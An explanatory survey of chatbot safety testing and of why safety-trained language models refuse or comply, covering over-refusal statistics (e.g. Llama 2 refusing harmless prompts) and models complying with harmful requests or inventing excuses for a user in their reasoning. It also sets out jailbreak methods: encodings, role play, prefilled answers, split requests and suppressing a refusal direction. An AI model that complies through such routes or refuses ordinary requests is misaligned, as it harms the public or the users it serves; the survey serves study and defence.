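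A single group produced both figures using the same product and presumably the same standard, so the doubling from 41% to 82% gives some idea of how much a simple bypass can change a result. Anyone quoting a headline rate also needs to say which kind of request it covers, because a reader who saw only the 82% might take it for the rate an ordinary child would get.

The results of the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, are harder to summarize as a rate. The institute's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay reliably enough that the institute said this protection held up, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new version.

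Part of the institute's complaint concerned parental alerts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. The November study also found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. Alerts and refusals are separate systems, and either could fail while the other worked, so a single "safety" score can hide which one needs repair.

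### What should count as help

In earlier work, the GAO listed several kinds of harmful content, including information for building weapons, help with crimes or self-harm, and the production of deepfakes. It added that a system may also cause harm inadvertently by failing to discourage an interest in self-harm. Testers who don't count such failures will miss replies that leave a vulnerable person worse off, but counting them means marking some replies as harmful even though the model gave no instructions and broke no explicit rule.

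Many replies also fall between help and refusal. A model might decline the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest, or respond to a question about a weapon with the weapon's history. In the company's breakdown for the GAO, redirections of this sort were about as common as refusals. A test that scores every reply as either compliance or refusal has to count redirections as one or the other. If it counts them as compliance, a model whose replies are one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals and one-third redirections could be recorded as failing to refuse two times in three, even if none of the replies would help an attacker.

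Researchers usually use the term "uplift" for the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available sources, such as a web search. Suppose 10 out of 100 people draw up a viable plan using only a search engine, and 15 out of another 100 succeed using both a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is 5 percentage points, whether the chatbot complied with 90% of their requests or 9%. A model that always complies but only repeats the first page of search results gives less uplift than one that rarely complies but supplies something hard to find when it does.

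According to the GAO's summary, the information its investigators got was not new, but the platforms put it together into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The claimed speedup is plausible, since gathering and checking scattered information is most of the work in many kinds of planning. But the GAO ran only four tests, all with chatbots, so it had no measure of how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine and no AI. The CCDH and NBC tests don't show whether chatbots speed up planning either, because they measured what the models wrote and not what a person could do with it.

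Some real attackers use these products, so the danger isn't confined to tests. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that in September an AI company disclosed an unsuccessful attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with its model. The CCDH says in its summary of its study, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, that OpenAI staff had flagged a suspect in a Canadian school shooting for using ChatGPT in ways linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. We can't tell from these cases how often models help, because people who give up after a refusal seldom make the news.

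### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every request would have scored perfectly in the GAO's, the CCDH's and NBC's tests, but it would be useless. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Researchers have to measure it alongside how often a model answers harmful requests, much as doctors need to know both how many sick people a test misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags.

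The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as ones that use the word "kill" about a computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, running with Meta's standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Llama 2 was an unusually cautious model from 2023, and its results show how bad over-refusal could get when developers pushed hard for refusals.

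OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024), a much larger test of the same kind, found that models which refused more of the toxic prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones. Much of the apparent improvement in safety therefore came from a greater tendency to refuse in general. A model that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would refuse the toxic ones and answer the harmless ones, but a single refusal rate doesn't measure that ability.

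Developers have since reported far lower rates. In the late-2025 system cards for its Claude 4.5 models, Anthropic said that they refused well under 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favors the newer models, because Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts to cause mistakes, whereas Anthropic used its own requests, which may be easier. Even so, the fall from 38% to under 1% is so large that the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain all of it.

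Even if a model refuses only a small share of harmless requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will refuse 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals will be mistakes. Cutting over-refusal to 0.1% would reduce the mistaken refusals to 999, about as many as the correct ones. The model would still answer the other ten harmful requests, and the people who sent them could try again.

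## Why does a model trained to refuse comply anyway?

Safety training makes a refusal the likely reply to a harmful request, but it leaves the model able to write the harmful answer. So the model may comply if anything keeps the refusal from starting. The user's other instructions may outweigh the training to refuse, the request may look unlike anything in the safety training, or the model may be halfway through a sentence before the harm becomes clear. Sometimes the model can't distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one, because a criminal and a person with a good reason can send the same words.

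Each of these explanations has some evidence, mostly from small open models or from chat models that are now several years old. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) described the mechanisms behind jailbreaks as still poorly understood.

### Helpfulness against refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that most later work starts from. One is that the model has competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a user might add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that make an ordinary refusal hard to write. Training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, and once the reply has begun in the required form, a refusal is also an unlikely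 continuation.

To test this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the developers' red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with one when asked plainly, and Claude v1.3 with none. With added instructions of this kind, GPT-4 complied with eight. When the researchers reversed the instructions, GPT-4 complied with none, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective and conclude that making models larger won't remove it. They point to the penalty in InstructGPT's training for drifting from the earlier model, but OpenAI set that penalty so low that it probably explains little. A more likely source is the clash between helpfulness and harmlessness in the preference data, which Bai and colleagues had already measured at Anthropic.

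If helpfulness in general pushes against refusal, then reminding a model to be helpful should make it comply more. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this on four open models. They filled the earlier part of a conversation with examples of an assistant giving help, some with harmless requests and some with harmful ones, and then sent one of 1,404 new harmful requests. To separate the two influences, they fitted

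$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

where $P$ is the chance of compliance, $N_h$ the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. A positive $\beta_2$ would mean that ordinary helpfulness spills over into harmful compliance. For Gemma 4 31B it was −0.20, so by this formula 32 harmless examples would cut the odds of compliance by half. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar figure. OLMo 3.1 32B showed no significant effect, and for GPT-OSS-20B the same 32 examples would raise the odds by only 12%.

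In these finished models, ordinary helpfulness does little to weaken refusal and can even strengthen it. But in an earlier version of OLMo, fine-tuned only on example answers, harmless examples in the conversation did increase harmful compliance. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The conflict that Wei and colleagues described therefore seems real, but preference training can reduce it. However, examples in a conversation are only a rough substitute for a training objective.

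Persuasion may exploit the same conflict. In 2026, Penn Today reported on Wharton School research in which basic persuasion techniques that work on people also led models to bypass their safeguards. An equally possible explanation is that models have learned from human writing how people respond to persuasion.

### Requests unlike the training examples

The other explanation in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from a vast range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. The model can therefore follow some kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse.

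Wei and colleagues got their clearest evidence by writing requests in an encoding that people can't read at a glance. GPT-4 could read it and complied with 34% of the 32 requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mainly because it couldn't make sense of the text. The more able model was less safe here because it could read requests in a form that its training to refuse hadn't covered.

Safety training can work against one kind of jailbreak and fail against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, and it even refused a harmless test question under role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods that Wei and colleagues tried got an answer from Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

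*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea, proposing that techniques a model resists separately may work in combination because the mixture is further from anything in the safety training. Wei and colleagues' figures support this for Claude but not for GPT-4. Three techniques that worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests to Claude worked on 66% when combined, compared with about 48% expected if each had its own independent chance of succeeding. For GPT-4, the combination worked on 56% of requests, slightly below the expected 61%.

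Newer reasoning models show a similar gap when they have to work out what a request is for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every time when the harmful aim was stated plainly somewhere in the text. They refused less reliably when they had to infer the aim from fragments, even though they were able to infer it.

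Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because they couldn't see the models' training data or internal workings. They predicted which kinds of prompt would work, and many did, but a prompt can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. The two categories are also loose enough that almost any jailbreak fits one of them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-category explanation a prominent hypothesis.

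### Only a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B to see where in an answer safety training has its effect. They found that the two versions of each model differed mainly in the first few tokens.

On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Llama's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but when its replies were made to start with a short refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The rate for Gemma's base version fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. A base model has had no safety training, yet it will usually continue a refusal that has been started for it, so safety training can achieve most of its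 effect by making the opening words of a refusal likely.

To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues wrote out a harmful answer to each instruction and went through it token by token. At each position $k$, they compared the chat model's predictions for the next token with the base model's, using a measure called KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

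Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability a model gives to token $v$, given the instruction and the answer so far. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the base model gives the refusal 10% and the chat model gives it 98%, the divergence is 2.16. If the probabilities for another pair of tokens later in the answer are 55–45 in one model and 50–50 in the other, the divergence is 0.005. In both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was high for the first few tokens and then much lower, so well into a harmful answer the chat model predicted text almost as its base model would.

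A chat model that gets past the opening of a harmful answer should therefore continue it. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models partway into a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the prewritten part grew longer.

They suggest that training stays shallow because it contains hardly any examples of an answer that begins with harmful advice and then refuses. People who write example answers don't write them that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so training rarely penalises them.

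Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that would apply even with better examples. A language model learns little from a token it already expects. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. The push is 0.98 for a refusal's opening word with a probability of 2%, but only 0.05 for a later word that already has a probability of 95%, so nearly all the learning happens at the start. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer.

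The effect is probably weaker than this example implies. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token, but the probabilities they measured levelled off at around 50%, where the push is still about half its maximum. They also found that a model well into a refusal could still be diverted into a harmful answer, so the number of protected tokens is only part of the problem.

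Qi and colleagues' measurements may not carry over to reasoning models, whose first tokens begin a chain of thought. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen3's reasoning had to be switched off, because otherwise the model's first word was "Okay" whatever it went on to do. Shallowness isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each request before answering. In that model, the divergence spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

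Even when its refusal behaviour is shallow, a model can still represent the harm in what it is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the model often refused to continue. The information was available throughout the answer, but the model made little use of it during ordinary generation.

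### A direction for refusal

Inside a model, the activation for each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those numbers, and how far a point lies along it may indicate how strongly something is present, such as a language or a mood. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

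$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If activations had only two numbers, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two kinds of request.

A difference like this might accompany refusal without causing it, so Arditi and colleagues altered it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction barely changed the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, the score on GSM8K's school word problems changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

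The refusal direction may help explain how a jailbreak works inside the model. Arditi and colleagues examined only one machine-generated jailbreak, on the smallest of the models. When it was added to harmful requests, the activations lay about as far along the refusal direction as they did for harmless requests. The parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful instruction attended to the added text instead. The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for the largest commercial models. They also could not say whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

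Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Each cone contains up to five basic directions and every mixture of them, and every mixture the researchers sampled influenced refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crimes, of incomplete questions and of tasks a model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. These figures may overstate what the kinds share, because Joad and colleagues measured most of the directions from the same set of harmless prompts. If the points for the harmless prompts and two kinds of refusal were all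 equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless prompts to the two kinds would have a similarity of exactly 0.5. Kinds of refusal that had nothing in common could therefore produce similarities in this range.

Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30–50% of refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. So Arditi and colleagues were right that a single control can switch safety refusals on and off, but that control doesn't account for all of the model's refusals.

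According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for recognising harm and a separate one for refusing. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. Separate directions would also resolve a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues had noted between their results and earlier work. A jailbreak suppressed their refusal direction, but in the earlier work a model's representation of harm survived a similar jailbreak.

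### The machinery for harmful answers

A failed refusal explains why an answer starts, but something in the model must still produce the harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for it among the parameters of three open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each parameter $W$ they calculated

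$$I = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is low when the model finds a given harmful answer likely. The score estimates what would happen if the parameter were zero. With $W = 0.2$ and a gradient of −0.05, $I$ is −0.01, so removing the parameter would raise $L$ by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

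Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks and left most other abilities intact. Removing parameters chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same parameters. The trimmed models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the harmful output, so the removal had not erased the knowledge behind it.

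Safety training seems to create this separation. The separation was much weaker in base models and absent in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was instruction-tuned without explicit safety training. Across OLMo 3 checkpoints, a separation that didn't depend on refusal appeared only with direct preference optimisation, the same stage at which Dai and Patel saw helpfulness stop leading to harmful compliance. Safety training therefore changes the model more deeply than its effect on the first few tokens suggests, though it leaves the harmful ability in place.

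This doesn't fully explain how models write harmful text. Orgad and colleagues showed that the parameters are necessary, but a model can't write anything with them alone. The trimmed models also refused harmless questions about money, which suggests that some of the parameters hold refusal back. Part of the fall in harmful answers came from this increase in refusals, but harmful output also dropped in tests where the researchers had disabled refusal.

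### Finishing the sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examined how the same model processed a jailbreak. The prompt never named its dangerous subject, so the model had to work it out while answering. Claude began to comply, writing one sentence of harmful information, and then said it couldn't give detailed instructions.

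Claude started answering because its activations did not yet represent the dangerous subject as a whole. It assembled the word for that subject from separate pieces, so the whole word existed only once Claude had written it. Even then, the features for harmful requests were only weakly active. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to a concept.) Claude had identified the subject but had not connected it to the request for instructions. When the researchers artificially strengthened a feature for that connection, Claude could refuse at once.

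Those features became active once Claude had restated the request in its own words, but by then it was in the middle of a sentence, and the chance that it would break off with a direct refusal was about 5%. A few words later, it still avoided giving specifics in about 30% of its possible continuations. After the first specific detail, it nearly always finished the sentence or clause, because stopping would have made the text ungrammatical or inconsistent. It refused at the start of the next sentence, where a change of direction reads naturally.

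Models have a similar problem with the first digit of a sum. In both cases, a chain of thought may help by letting the model work out what it is dealing with before it commits to an answer.

The detailed evidence for this pull comes from one prompt on one model, and with slightly different wording Claude was likely to refuse earlier. The researchers also tested the role of sentence breaks by suppressing the features that respond to them. Claude either refused more directly or kept complying, depending on whether they let its attention change as well. They concluded that attention carried a key part of the mechanism, which their method could not trace. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

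### What the model cannot know

A letter asking customers to confirm their payment details may come from a bank or from a thief. A model asked to write one can't check who is asking or what will happen to the letter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that this makes it hopeless to prevent misuse by fixing the model alone. They compared the attempt to making a computer that can't be used for bad things, in a line quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024).

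People disagree about such requests too. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) asked people about seven requests worded so that they could come from an honest user or a malicious one. The last column of the table shows the remainder, who were presumably inclined to answer.

| Subject | Inclined to refuse | Neutral or unsure | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
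| Gaslighting | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Fraud | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| Identity theft | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Theft | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| Cyber attack | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| Bomb making | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Pornography | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

No policy would satisfy everyone in this group. Even on bomb making, a third of them did not lean towards refusing.

A user can also split a harmful project into a series of harmless-looking questions. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), GPT-5 answered 1% of a set of dangerous questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the harmless-looking questions the researchers had split them into. A model should probably answer many of those smaller questions.

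A professional who is unsure about a request can ask the reason for it. Mental health workers interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) thought chat models do this badly, and both they and ordinary users wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. Such questions would help honest users who had worded a request clumsily, but would do less to stop dishonest users, because the model can't check their answers.

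Missing information doesn't excuse every failure. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is objectionable whatever the context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The reply seems right about the clearest cases, because the model doesn't need to know who is asking if almost nobody has a good reason to want an answer.

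### When compliance is the policy

Developers mean to allow some replies that an outside tester would count as harmful. In an early example, OpenAI put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT. Refusing also has drawbacks. *Blind Refusal* (2026) criticises models for declining to help people get round unjust or absurd rules, but it treats separately any request whose answer would contain knowledge that someone could reuse to do serious harm elsewhere. A developer that draws a similar line will accept some misuse to keep its model useful, and the model will sometimes help a bad actor even though the training worked as intended.

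A developer's choice of policy can't explain why a model refuses a plain request but grants the same request in disguise. Wei and colleagues chose requests that the developers themselves had treated as harmful, and GPT-4 and Claude refused nearly all of them when asked plainly. Jailbreaks that work on such requests are therefore failures by the developers' own standard. Help that a policy permits can also be harmful. If the policy allows most of what an attacker needs, the policy itself may be at fault.

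When a model complies with a harmful request, it can be hard to tell whether its developer chose to allow the request or is tolerating a known failure. In a proposal connected with its Fable models, Anthropic noted that some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour while others unlock a wide range of dangerous output, but that there is no agreed way to rate their severity.

### Which explanations compete?

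Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives are alternative explanations for why a particular jailbreak works. If the model failed to recognise the request as harmful, its safety training didn't generalise to that request. If it recognised the harm and helped anyway, another objective outweighed refusal. Researchers can check which happened because the model has separate signals for harm and refusal.

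*HARC* (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals for three jailbreaks. With a role-play prompt, the harm signal stayed strong as the model read the request while the refusal signal fell, as competing objectives would predict. When the request was hidden in computer code, both signals fell and the prompt looked much like a harmless one, which fits mismatched generalisation. The third jailbreak, which rewords requests automatically, fits neither explanation neatly, because the harm signal fell while the refusal signal rose. Both explanations are therefore probably correct, but for different jailbreaks.

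With the role-play and rewording jailbreaks, both signals then came back strongly while the model was writing its answer. We would expect this if safety training acts mainly on the opening tokens and a model tends to finish what it has begun. Both effects can therefore add to either of the original failures, and they explain why a model that doesn't refuse at the start often doesn't refuse later.

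The findings about directions and parameters describe where in a model refusal and harmful writing take place, so they are compatible with explanations of why training fell short. The single direction and the cone, however, are rival descriptions of the same thing. Nobody has yet sorted a large, representative sample of real harmful replies by cause, so the share each explanation accounts for is unknown. Better recognition of harm would prevent some of those replies, but not the ones where nothing in the request reveals the user's purpose.

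## Can training in mathematics weaken refusals, and can safety training weaken mathematics?

Both can happen. Small open models that answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests have answered 60% or more after training on mathematics, science or code. Training one such model to refuse cut its score on school word problems from 81% to 27%. Mixing a few dozen safety examples into the reasoning training can preserve most refusals, and safety training damages mathematical ability less when its examples are in the model's own words.

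Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Nobody has published comparable before-and-after figures for the leading commercial models.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own products, such as a tutor for school pupils. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

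Training on Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly raised it somewhat less. Refusals of requests about fraud and malware weakened more than most, perhaps because the original safety training covered some subjects better than others. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

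Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The other was that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and training only on helpful answers could lead a model to favor helpfulness. They could not tell from their experiments which cause was responsible.

### Mathematics questions and lists

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. Training on an example nudges every parameter of the model, and the example's gradient, $g$, describes the direction of the nudge. If two examples have similar gradients, learning one also makes the other more likely. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the model's loss on another example $z'$ falls by about

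$$\eta \; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

The researchers ranked harmless examples by whether their gradients looked more like those of harmful answers or those of refusals. They also made a second ranking by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples at a time and measured how often it gave a fully harmful answer to 520 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no fully harmful answers.

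Training on the top 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 66.5% with the gradient ranking and 71.0% with the other ranking. That is about as bad as training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). The bottom 100 examples in the gradient ranking gave only 3.8%.

In one version of the ranking, 32 of the top 100 examples were mathematics questions, either calculations or unit conversions. In another, 45 were requests for a list. He and his colleagues then tested both formats without the ranking, by picking examples of each at random.

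| 100 training examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| Random lists, from Alpaca | 39.4% |
| Random mathematics, from Alpaca | 56.3% |
| Random word problems, from GSM8K | 41.0% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The last row suggests that the form of an answer matters a lot, because the rewriting hardly changed what the answers said. Training on mathematics may therefore do some of its damage because the answers start straight away. He and colleagues conjecture that such examples teach a model to open with something other than a refusal, which would matter if safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. Gradient similarity explains less, because GSM8K and lists did about the same damage even though GSM8K's similarity to harmful answers was 0.01 and that of lists was 0.05.

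Training on the random word problems raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K only from 18.4% to 21.0%. Training on the 100 word problems that looked safest raised it to 19.2%, with a much lower rate of harmful answers (19.4%). He and colleagues call the two accuracies similar, but the safer set produced less than a third of the gain.

The problem extends beyond Llama 2. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on GSM8K also substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

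### Is it the reasoning or just the format?

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) at King's College London tried to separate the effect of mathematical reasoning from that of exposure to mathematical text. They fine-tuned eight open models on several sets of mathematics problems. Training on calculations without worked steps raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 0.9 percentage points, while training on GSM8K, which includes worked solutions, raised it by about 5. When the researchers kept the questions but had the models only copy text from them, the rate did not rise (−0.05 points).

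So reading mathematics questions isn't enough to weaken refusals. The averages include large differences between models, though. After training on plain calculations, the rate rose by 12 points in Qwen3-4B and fell by nearly 5 points in OLMo2-1B.

The style of reasoning mattered more than its subject. The researchers had another model edit worked solutions to include mental shortcuts, such as seeking to confirm a first guess. These solutions contained no harmful content and still reached the right answers, but training on them raised harmful responses by about 15 points on average. Training on solutions edited to remove the shortcuts raised harmful responses by about 2 points on average, though it lowered them in five of the eight models.

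### Innocent motives for harmful requests

A reasoning model can also reason its way into complying with a harmful request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama and Phi. They included three sizes of s1.1, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers), Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. The models' developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code.

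The researchers sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and afterwards they did so 60–95% of the time. The marking was strict, since a mostly unhelpful reply with one significant detail counted as harmful. Qi's and He's teams counted only replies with the worst score, so their rates aren't comparable. The strict marking can't explain the rise, though, because the same standard applied before and after the training.

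In many cases, the chain of thought contained an excuse that the user had not offered. For a request about stealing customers' card details, the excuse might be that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical or that some legal exception might apply. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 for the most common phrases of this kind and found none, so the model had not simply copied them from those examples.

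Excuses preceded only about 20–60% of the harmful answers, however. The rest need another explanation, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

The models could still recognise harm. In over 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain of thought also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. This classification result is limited evidence, because every request was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

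### What the activations showed

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach looked for two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it came from. One separated complying from refusing, and the other separated requests the model treated as harmful from those it treated as safe. The two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

When Qwen finished reading a harmful request, its activations lay far towards refusal, whereas s1.1's already lay far towards compliance before it had written any reasoning. The excuses in its reasoning then pushed them further towards compliance. The researchers took 102 chains of thought with excuses and had the model rewrite each sentence that made an excuse until it no longer did, keeping everything before it the same.

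| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten, without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the excuses themselves cause the shift. Artificially raising the perceived harm after an excuse also brought refusals back. It is less clear whether reasoning training changed how harmful a request seems to the model at first. Before the reasoning began, one way of calculating the direction put harmful requests on the safe side and another put them on the harmful side. By both methods, perceived harm fell when the model made an excuse.

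A small amount of safety data undid most of the damage. Yong and Bach trained s1.1-7B again from Qwen, adding 50 examples in which a model checks a harmful request against a safety policy and then refuses. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the science and mathematics tests. In a similar experiment with Llama, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. Jailbreaks still worked more often, succeeding 19.7% of the time against the retrained s1.1 on one large collection.

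After retraining, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model had a weaker tendency to comply and refused anyway.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Most of the models above learned by imitating worked solutions. A developer can instead reward a model whenever its final answer is correct. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this kind of reinforcement learning leaves refusals intact.

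Their argument treats an answer as following one of several possible paths, $r$. Suppose path $r$ leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$, and training penalises drift from the original model with strength $\beta$. The best possible trained model then chooses the path with probability

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two paths start out equally likely, one always succeeds and the other always fails, then with $\beta = 0.5$ their probabilities become 88% and 12%. For a harmful request, no path earns a reward for correct mathematics, so $g$ is zero everywhere and nothing should change.

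A chat model uses the same parameters for every request, so training it on mathematics can also change how it responds to harmful requests. If the training includes only mathematics problems, neither the reward nor the penalty directly controls those responses.

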